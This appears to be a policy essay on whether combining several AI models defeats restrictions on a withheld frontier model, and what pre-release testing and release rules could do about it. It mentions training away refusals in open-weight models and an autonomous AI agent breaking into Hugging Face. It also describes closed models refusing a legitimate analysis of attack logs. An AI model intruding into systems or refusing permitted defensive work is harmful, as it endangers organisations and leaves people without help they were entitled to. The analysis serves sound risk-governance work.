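On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to let the government test future models before release if they advance abilities relevant to national security.

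Even a short suspension is expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who argues that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. This short lead also limits what a restriction can achieve for security. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had on its own passed Fable 5's score on the Progress Index, a measure of general ability. A combination of models therefore weakens a restriction only if it is available before the next strong open-weight model, or if it provides an ability in which single open-weight models lag further behind.

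### What the substitutes matched

OpenRouter announced the June version of Fusion on the day of the order, and advertised its cheap panel as a near match for Fable 5 at half the cost. OpenRouter had presented a first version in May, before Fable 5 was on sale, so Fusion was not a response to the order. Sakana AI's launch of Fugu later in June was partly a response. Sakana AI cited the export controls as evidence that relying on a single company is risky, and promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If a provider restricted access, Fugu would send requests to other providers instead.

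Both substitutes came close to Fable 5 on some benchmarks, OpenRouter's cheap panel on research reports and Fugu Ultra on coding, science and reasoning. Neither combination included Fable 5 or Mythos, so their scores came from models that remained available.

These results provide little evidence about the abilities that prompted the restriction. DRACO covers ten fields, none of which is computer security. Two days after the launch, Thomas added a Q&A saying that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable. He noted that DRACO contains no long tasks, which are Fable's particular strength. Sakana AI published praise from a security engineer who had used Fugu for a complete security assessment, but this is one customer's account of routine checks, not a comparison with Mythos 5.

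The order withheld several abilities at once, and some were much rarer than others. The ensembles approached Fable 5's general skill at research and coding. Weaker single models, including one that anyone could download, also showed the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it didn't require an ensemble. Mythos 5's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was the rare ability. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and neither OpenRouter's announcement nor Sakana AI's shows a combination coming close.

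### Substitutes that depend on other closed models

OpenRouter's cheap panel was an alternative to one Anthropic model, but it relied on another, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its final reports. The panel remained available because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. OpenRouter's highest-scoring ensemble had Fable 5 as one of its two panel members, so users lost access to that ensemble on the day OpenRouter announced it.

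If the order had also covered Opus 4.8, OpenRouter could have gone back to Gemini 3 Flash, which it used as its aggregator in May. But Gemini is also a closed model from a US company, as are all three worker models that Sakana AI names for the launch version of Fugu. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

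A service that can swap models therefore protects its customers if one provider raises its prices, has an outage or loses its licence to sell. It offers much less protection if a government restricts every strong model within its reach. Only the ensemble's open-weight models would then remain, because no order can delete the copies of Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro that people have already downloaded. Neither OpenRouter nor TrustedRouter reported a score for an ensemble made only of open-weight models, so the gap between such an ensemble and Fable 5 is unknown.

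### Would a network of models always lead?

Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher who used to work at DeepMind, drew a much stronger conclusion from Fusion's results. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he argues that a network of models will always beat the best single one. He reasons that different models make different mistakes, so a weighted combination cancels many of them out. He adds that an ensemble indirectly pools the data, computing and talent of every company whose models it includes. If a company builds a stronger model, the network adds it and moves ahead again, just as the early internet grew stronger with each large computer that joined it.

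Trask therefore thinks that neither a company nor a country can control the frontier for long. He points out that within a day of the ban on Fable, OpenRouter was offering what he considers better quality. He also reports that in his own experiment about six months earlier, a combination of models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

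Part of this argument is sound. Let v(m) be the score of a single model m, and let V(S) be the best score that anyone could get by combining the models in a set S. One way to combine them is to use the best member and ignore the rest, so

V(S) ≥ v(m) for every model m in S.

The guarantee covers only models in the set. If a developer or government withholds a model w, the network cannot call it, so w is not in S and V(S) may well be lower than v(w). Trask's argument therefore works for models that are for sale, but it gives no reason to expect that a network will match a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

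Real ensembles also fall short of V(S) because their builders don't always know which answers to trust. Trask expects scores to keep rising as more models are added, but in OpenRouter's May tests, adding a third closed model to a pair didn't raise the score. Ensembles are further limited by the mistakes their models share, which is one reason six open-weight models together found fewer errors in mathematics papers than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

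On very long tasks, the distance can be too large for any method that picks among finished attempts. Amazon (2026) published scores for its open-weight model Ergo and twelve other models on an internal benchmark called Ultra Long Horizon. Ergo completed 20.5% of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1%, GLM-5.3 9.7%, and five other open-weight models 15.5% between them. A pooled score cannot be higher than the sum of the individual scores. One run of each of the eight models would thus complete at most

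20.5 + 13.1 + 9.7 + 15.5 = 58.8%

of the tasks, even if no two models ever succeeded at the same one. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6% alone. Amazon designed this benchmark and ran the tests, but any bias would probably favour Ergo and so raise the open-weight total. Repeated runs could push the total above 58.8%, and so could models that share the work on each task instead of attempting it separately. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work in the same announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 65.2%, so on some tasks an open-weight network would need only a small gain to lead.

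Companies with closed models can build ensembles too, including from models nobody else has. Trask himself mentions that combining Claude Opus with itself works well, and OpenRouter's highest scores came from closed ensembles. If combining models raises every score, including that of the company with the best model, the ranking could stay the same.

Another objection, from a reader's comment on Trask's essay, is that providers of closed models could forbid customers to blend them with others. Trask's recipe for matching the frontier cheaply starts with a closed frontier model and adds a cheaper closed model and the best open-weight one, so it needs at least one provider's permission. A provider could easily enforce a ban against a service that advertises blending, but would have more trouble enforcing it against a customer who asks each model an ordinary question and combines the answers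 on their own computer. Providers also have a reason to allow blending, because they earn money from every call an ensemble makes to their models.

The reader's second worry was that large laboratories might also stop others from training on their models' outputs, which might leave open-weight models further behind. Developers cannot refuse the use of weights they have already published, so a network of only open-weight models would resist companies and governments better than other versions of Trask's idea. But his main evidence comes from ensembles that included closed models.

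### What pre-release tests measure

Before releasing a model, many developers check it against capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds as a shared component of twelve companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon. The policies focus mainly on help with making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and automated AI research. Developers use sets of test questions, ask experts to try to get harmful help from the model, and sometimes compare how well people do a task with and without it. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary precautions.

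Safety frameworks usually assess a single developer's models. Amazon's central promise in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, for example, covers only the company's own frontier models. If one of them passes a set level of risk, Amazon will not release it unless suitable protections are in place. An ensemble of Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a model developed by Amazon or any other single company, so each developer can keep its promise while no one is responsible for what the two models can do together.

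For open-weight releases, developers also consider marginal risk, which is the added risk from a release given what people can already do with existing models and tools. They usually compare the new model with the best existing one. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 60 on some test of dangerous ability, the best available model scores 52, and a new one scores 50. The new model appears to add nothing, and both are below the threshold, but together they might score 62 if they succeed on different items.

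In the notation above, with E for the set of existing models and m for the new one, the usual comparison measures

v(m) − (the highest v(e) for any e in E),

whereas the amount that the release adds, once people can combine models, is

V(E ∪ {m}) − V(E).

How well a model scores alone can differ considerably from how much it adds to other models. In the cancer study by Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 ranked only fifth on the guideline questions, yet pooling it with the best model raised the score more than pooling any other model did. An actual ensemble would probably have gained less than this from including it.

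Counting combinations can also make a release look safer. If the existing models score 62 together, a new model that scores 61 alone would beat the best single one by nine points but might add very little to what people can do. A regulator who ignores combinations can therefore either underestimate or overestimate the risk of a release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published test of an open-weight model before release is probably still OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier open releases came with reports on how often the model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the role of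 an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and in hacking, with access to a command line. They compared the results with existing open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas.

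In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web access. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological capability and would not substantially advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They had not retrained the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

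The study did include self-ensembles. Taking a majority vote among repeated runs did not improve results on a multiple-choice biology test, and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps improved its hacking only slightly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They think a well-funded group working in private could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

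The study did not combine gpt-oss with different models. It mentions "ensembling with other LLMs" only in a list of untried methods that might have raised the scores, even though DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were already available for the comparison. The poor results from repeated runs do not show how a mixture would have performed, because another model might know things that gpt-oss does not. The study also cites earlier research that found adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

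Wallace and colleagues also warn about relying on marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as the series takes open-weight models to a dangerous level. For example, if the danger threshold is a score of 60, models start at 45 and each release gains two points, the eighth release is the first above the threshold, though it adds no more than each of the seven before it. They therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which is what the model can do regardless of what else is available.

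Combining models makes this problem harder. A developer who checks absolute risk one model at a time will notice when the best single score approaches 60. But several models that all score 50 can have different strengths, so each new one can raise what the set can do together while the best single score stays the same. Neither the marginal nor the absolute check would show this change unless someone ran the models together.

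### The open-weight framework of November 2026

The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process of releasing a powerful open-weight model. It was written for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It advises developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. Because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after release, it should be considered dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model.

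The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model with basic precautions, but they should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its release, nobody can recall it, and only external measures can help, such as restrictions on the websites that host it.

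Under the framework, developers looking for the worst case should consider everything that someone might do to the weights, including further training, direct editing, compression, distillation and merging with other models. Distillation and merging involve several models, but they produce a single new one, which a developer can test like any other. The list does not include separate models working on a task together, so a developer could follow every recommendation on testing without running its model alongside a competitor's.

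The rules for repeating a test have a similar gap. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or form of release. The list covers only changes to the developer's own model or how it is released. It omits the arrival of a competitor's new model, which can change what a combination of models can do even when the first model's weights stay the same.

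The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. It calls for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models that exceed the frontier, and only simplified checks for models well below it. This uses limited resources sensibly if people run each model alone. But a middling model with unusual strengths could matter more in a combination than expected from its rank, as MiniMax M2.7 did in the cancer study, and it would receive the lightest scrutiny.

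In their framework, Tse and colleagues warn, as the gpt-oss study does, that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend calls for different thresholds. That review would be a good time to consider combinations of models too, though Tse and colleagues describe it as a check on successive releases that each look acceptable on their own.

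They give Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. In August 2026, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave outsiders time to find problems while Z.ai could still withhold the weights. They describe tests of GLM-5.3 but don't mention testing it with other models.

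### What the scores of Kimi, Ergo and Mistral leave open

Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Amazon (Ergo) and Mistral (Mistral Large 4) released large open-weight models late in 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can now run all three together. Amazon gives separate scores for each model, from which we can calculate a range for their pooled score. The pooled score must be at least the best individual score and at most the sum of the three, or 100% if the sum is higher. The table assumes one run of each model.

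| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Possible pooled score | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's internal software tasks) | 58.6% | 65.4% | 39.4% | 65.4–100% | 85.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3% | 46.2% | 30.1% | 63.3–100% | 65.2% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 3.1% | 35.7–60.1% | 70.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
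| Ultra Long Horizon | 13.1% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 20.5–41.1% | 72.6% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

On the last two benchmarks, but not the first two, the separate scores are enough to rule out matching the best closed model by choosing among the three models' attempts. On AI SWE, the pooled score could be 66% if the three models mostly succeed on the same tasks, or well above 85% if they do not. Only a joint test, or a list of which tasks each model completed, could settle the question.

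None of these benchmarks measures dangerous abilities, but the same arithmetic applies to tests that do. For a combination that only selects among the models' single attempts, separate tests are enough to show that it stays below the threshold if the models' scores add up to less than that threshold. If the scores add up to the threshold or more, separate tests can't settle whether the combination reaches it. A combination in which models build on one another's work can exceed the pooled score, so it would need a joint test whatever the separate scores are.

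The known precautions and outside tests for such models also apply to one model at a time. Moonshot's removal of hacking data may weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro but does not affect other models' abilities, and the finding about hacking by the British and American government institutes covers only Kimi K3. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared the safety of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with that of Claude Opus 4.8, and found that Opus resisted misuse much better. All of these except Nemotron were part of OpenRouter's cheap ensemble, but Ubicloud assessed each one separately.

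A combination of models is most likely to pass a capability threshold when its best member has almost reached it, because mixing models has usually added only a few points in fair comparisons. Larger gains are possible when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in the machine-learning competitions where five small models worked together. Some hacking tasks can be checked this way, since an attempt to get into a test system either works or fails. Advice on laboratory work is much harder to check, so an ensemble may be unable to select the right suggestion from those its members make.

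Testing every combination of models is impractical. The eight open-weight models in Amazon's comparison can form 56 different panels of three. Since any of the eight can be the aggregator, there are 448 possible ensembles, not counting different prompts or repeated runs. A ninth model would raise the number to 756. A developer could cover the most important cases by testing its model with the strongest available partners at release, but the results would start to go out of date as soon as another developer released a model.

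## What could release policy do about combinations?

Combinations matter for release policy if they make dangerous abilities available much sooner than single models would. One way to judge this is to convert an ensemble's gain in score into the time single models take to improve by the same amount.

### How much time a gain is worth

Suppose an ensemble of open-weight models scored 10 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, the scale behind Raschka's lag estimates. The 10 points are an assumption, not a measurement. The best closed model scored 368 on 3 December 2026, 93 days after closed models reached Kimi's 337 and 177 days after they reached the 323 of Amazon's Ergo. The closed frontier therefore rose by roughly

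(368 − 337) / 93 = 0.33 or (368 − 323) / 177 = 0.25

points a day. At those rates it gains 10 points in 30 to 40 days, so the ensemble would cut Kimi's lag from three months to about two.

This conversion is rough because the frontier moves in jumps. The ensemble would score 347, and its lag depends on when a closed model first scored that high. If Claude Fable 5.1 already did on 1 September, the ensemble would still be 93 days behind, and its gain would not shorten the lag. If no closed model reached 347 before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the ensemble would be 24 days behind, and the gain would shorten the lag by 69 days. The daily rates may also be too high, because Fable 5.1 was the first model to score at least 337, and if it scored more than that, the frontier has risen less since September.

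The result also depends on the index used and the ability measured. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points correspond to about four months, so 10 points would correspond to about five. A gain of 10 percentage points on a single benchmark is not equivalent to 10 points on either index. A one-month gain would remove about a third of Kimi's general lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking, and the same gain would remove only about a sixth of that.

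A gain of a month or two is a weak reason for sweeping new restrictions, since a better single model will soon provide the same ability. But the gain matters when a developer or government withholds a model to give defenders a few months to prepare, because the defenders would lose much of that time.

### Testing a model with partners

The most direct response is for developers to test a new model in combination with other companies' models before publishing its weights, using the same tests of dangerous abilities that they run on the model alone. Developers currently compare models instead of combining them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. It concluded that the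 release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The paper describes no test in which Inkling worked with another company's model.

Nobody can test every combination, and exhaustive testing is too expensive even for one model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who retrains a model can vary the data, the method, the number of steps and much else.

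If testers keep lists of which tasks each existing model solved, a developer can narrow the choice of partner models without running any ensemble. Suppose a new model solves 50 of 100 tasks. Partner A solves 52, of which 45 are the same, so the pair's pooled score (the number of tasks that at least one of them solves) is 50 + 52 − 45 = 57. Partner B solves only 40, but just 20 are the same, so the pooled score is 70. B is therefore the more worrying partner, even though it is weaker than A on its own. The lists don't have to reveal the questions, which is useful when the questions are sensitive.

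The choice should also reflect who might misuse the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before testing, developers describe potential attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An amateur would probably use a ready-made service that combines models, while a well-funded group could write its own software and run hundreds of attempts. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, which means few people can run several models of that size privately.

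A small set of tests might therefore pair the new model with the strongest partner, with the partner that has the highest pooled score, and with a closed model that handles only the harmless-looking parts of a task. The tests also need a self-ensemble of the new model as a control.

The computing for such tests can be cheap. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that a long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with each would cost about $472. Experts' time is a bigger expense. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Those four weeks are nearly as long as the lower estimate of how much time a 10-point gain is worth, but a developer could run the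 partner tests alongside its others.

A clean result would not prove that the model is safe in combination. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Such a test is still useful before an irreversible release. When the partners are open-weight models, the developer can also download them and run the test without a rival's permission.

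### Setting thresholds lower

A developer that cannot test many combinations can set a safety margin below its capability threshold. If the threshold is a score of T and combining models might raise the score by as much as g points, the developer acts when its model alone reaches T − g. With a threshold of 60 and a margin of 5, it would act at 55.

The EU code already requires a similar margin. Developers who sign it must allow for improvements made after the assessment and for capabilities that the tests missed. An untested combination fits both descriptions, though that part of the code does not mention it.

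The margin should vary with the task. It needs to be wider for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, than for laboratory advice.

If open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones, a margin equivalent to 10 points on the Progress Index would make safeguards necessary 30 to 40 days sooner. It would also require safeguards for models that add nothing to any combination. More seriously, it binds only the developer that adopts it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer might then lose users while misusers find an equally good model for their combination elsewhere.

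A common standard would address the second problem, and testing could reduce the first. A regulator could set a wide margin by default and allow a narrower one for any model that gained little when combined with the best available partners. This would give developers a reason to test their models with partners, and it would avoid delaying the release of models without unusual strengths.

### Releasing in stages

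Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, offering it through their own service first and publishing the weights last, if at all. Thinking Machines recommends widening access only as far as the evidence supports. It also suggests a stage where users can train the model on the company's machines without receiving the weights.

A hosted model is nearly as easy to combine with others as a downloaded one, so the developer can use this period to learn what its model adds to existing panels while it can still change its mind about releasing the weights. The developer has to ask for this information because its own records cover only the requests its model receives, not what other models do with the answers.

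The stages vary greatly in length. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its largest version. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement, and those of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out the same day.

Commey also gives a formula for whether a period reserved for defenders is long enough. Defenders benefit if they put protection in place before adversaries obtain an equivalent ability and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries succeed at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

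μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 for defenders, or about five months on average, and λ = 0.95 for adversaries, or just over a year. With these values, a 264-day period would succeed 66% of the time and an 11-day period 7%. Even an endless period would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries are sometimes faster. Kimi K3's 11 days gave defenders no head start, because Moonshot's service was open to everyone.

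Combining models gives adversaries another way to obtain the ability, which raises λ. If it added 0.5 to λ, the chance for the 264-day period would fall from 66% to 60%. The 0.5 is an invented figure, but any increase in λ lowers the chance, which weakens the argument for long delays. Commey suggests tying each stage to results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, rather than to dates, because defenders may not use the time they are given.

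### Reviewing released models together

Partner tests go out of date with each new release, so a public institute could repeat them. It would test the strongest open-weight models together and publish the best combined result or share it privately. Developers could then measure a new model's marginal risk against that result.

It would be better to repeat the review whenever a strong new open-weight model appears than every six months. A six-month interval would match the EU code, which requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least that often, but the closed frontier gains roughly 46 to 60 points on the Progress Index in that time, several times the assumed 10-point gain from combination. With the lists of solved tasks, the institute would have to test only the new model before recalculating the pooled scores.

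The institute would still have to decide which models to include. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, especially when testers must retrain each model to find out what it can do. Reviewing only the top few models would be feasible but could miss a middling model with unusual strengths.

It is also unclear what anyone could do about a bad result, because nobody can recall published weights. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach both. On this view, a ban would make a dangerous model much less convenient to use even if some copies remained. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are a gap and proposes cooperating with China to close it.

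Banning one model in a combination helps only if no other model can take its place. The institute could check this by removing that model and repeating the test. Even when a ban wouldn't help, the result would be useful as a warning to defenders and as evidence for the next release decision.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can also remove documents about dangerous subjects before training, which is more durable than teaching a finished model to refuse. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It also removed many harmless documents, so legitimate users lose some knowledge too. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and the filter that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss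 proved ineffective.

Combining models exposes a weakness in this approach. Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. An unfiltered model could supply that text, so someone could combine a weaker model that knows the facts with a stronger, filtered one that reasons well. Old models remain useful for this because their facts may still be correct long after newer models reason better.

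Filtering might still make misuse harder. Human experts search for technical answers better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models. A weak partner may also supply false information that the filtered model cannot recognise as false.

If all developers removed the same dangerous subjects from their training data, their new models would share the same gaps, and combining the models would not fill them. However, a single capable model released without this filtering would undo much of the benefit. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

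### Strengthening defences outside the models

Some defences work no matter how many models a misuser has. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger security for power grids and other critical infrastructure. A company that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences does not need to know whether the customer's plan came from one model or five. These defences also protect against misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

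Defensive work is slow and falls on many organisations. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the vulnerabilities. Zhang writes that defenders must guard against every working method of attack, though an attacker needs only one, and that early polling of experts suggests attackers may benefit more than defenders from AI in the short term.

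Outside defences therefore cannot justify releasing every model. But they are worth building under any release policy, because they do not depend on predicting which models people will combine. Testing can help set priorities. If a review finds that an ensemble is much better than its members at spotting flaws in one kind of software, defenders can check that software first.

### The case against restriction

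Every option that delays or prevents a release also withholds its benefits. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava diseases on phones without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Thinking Machines argues that researchers discovered how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study the weights directly.

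Open weights can also help defenders during an attack. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It tried closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey warns against generalising from this single case, since nobody compared the models under controlled conditions.

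Commey builds a model of whom a restriction really delays. It assumes that skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at random times, at average rates λ_S and λ_D. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S > λ_D, that is, when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If a model has usefulness q to some group, an immediate release raises the group's expected ability at time t by

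q × e^(−λt),

because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. Opportunistic misusers, who rarely look for substitutes, gain almost the full q.

Commey's list of substitutes includes theft, independent development, distillation and competitors' releases, but not combinations of existing models. Combinations are easy to add to the model because the rates of separate routes add up. The table below uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and assumes that combination adds 0.5 to the rate of any group that can use it. The figures are the increase in expected ability after one year, as a share of q.

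| Who can use combinations as a substitute | Release adds for adversaries | Release adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% | 50% |
| Adversaries only | 23% | 50% |
| Both | 23% | 30% |
| Defenders only | 39% | 30% |

If only adversaries can build a good ensemble, withholding the model mainly hurts defenders. Release helps adversaries more if only defenders can build one, for example because services that combine models exclude suspicious customers. The 0.5 is again a made-up value, and no one has measured any of these rates.

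The formula also shows why combination supports both sides of the debate. People who favour restriction can point to q, because a new model that fills gaps in existing ones is more useful to misusers than its own score suggests. But restriction prevents less if existing models can together replace the withheld one, so people who favour release can point to λ.

The larger effect depends partly on the time horizon. Suppose combination makes a released model 20% more useful to adversaries and also adds 0.5 per year to the rate at which they find substitutes. Combination then multiplies the benefit they get from release by 1.2 × e^(−0.5t), where t is in years. This factor is above 1 for about the first four months and below 1 after that. With these numbers, combination strengthens the case for a short delay but weakens the case for a long one.

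Commey's assumptions fit less well when combinations are added in this way. In Commey's model, a substitute is either adequate or not, but an ensemble may replace only some of a withheld model's abilities. The model also treats the routes as independent, but a competitor's release can both be a substitute and improve every ensemble.

A faster substitute is not enough to make release the better policy. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 sets of assumptions, open weights with safeguards gave the best outcome in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the sets tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. Widening the ranges of the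 assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, but in only 12.9% when they were fastest. It was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. Here too, combining models could either weaken or strengthen the case for controlled access. It gives skilled adversaries another substitute, which would weaken the case, but an easy-to-use commercial service could give more opportunists a capability they could not have assembled themselves, which would strengthen it.

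### What current and proposed rules say

The EU code comes closer to covering combinations than the other rules and proposals discussed here. It lists access to other AI models, and interactions with them, among the possible sources of risk. It also directs developers to draw out at least as much of a model's capability in tests as realistic misusers could. If those misusers would combine models, a developer following the code should arguably do the same. But the code does not explicitly require developers to test their models in combination with other developers' models.

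Some of the code's exemptions depend on comparing one model with another. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than a reference model the developer has already found acceptable, and if the developer foresees no materially different danger. The code specifies that "model" here means a single version. A new model could meet the score requirement and still add a great deal to an ensemble.

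The six-monthly updates have a similar gap. A developer can skip an update if its model's abilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. Access to other AI models is a possible affordance under the code, so a strong new partner model might count as a change, though this is unclear. The strictest duties also might not cover a weaker model with unusual strengths, since the experts who led the drafting expected those duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

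In the United States, the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models as of August 2026, according to MacCarthy. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. None was law on 4 December. The reported powers apply to individual models and their developers, so it is unclear who would be responsible for an ensemble of several companies' models.

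On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). They also want the US to build up its own open models. For an American contractor, such a ban would remove Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek from any ensemble, leaving Ergo as the strongest open-weight member, but it would not stop a misuser from combining all four.
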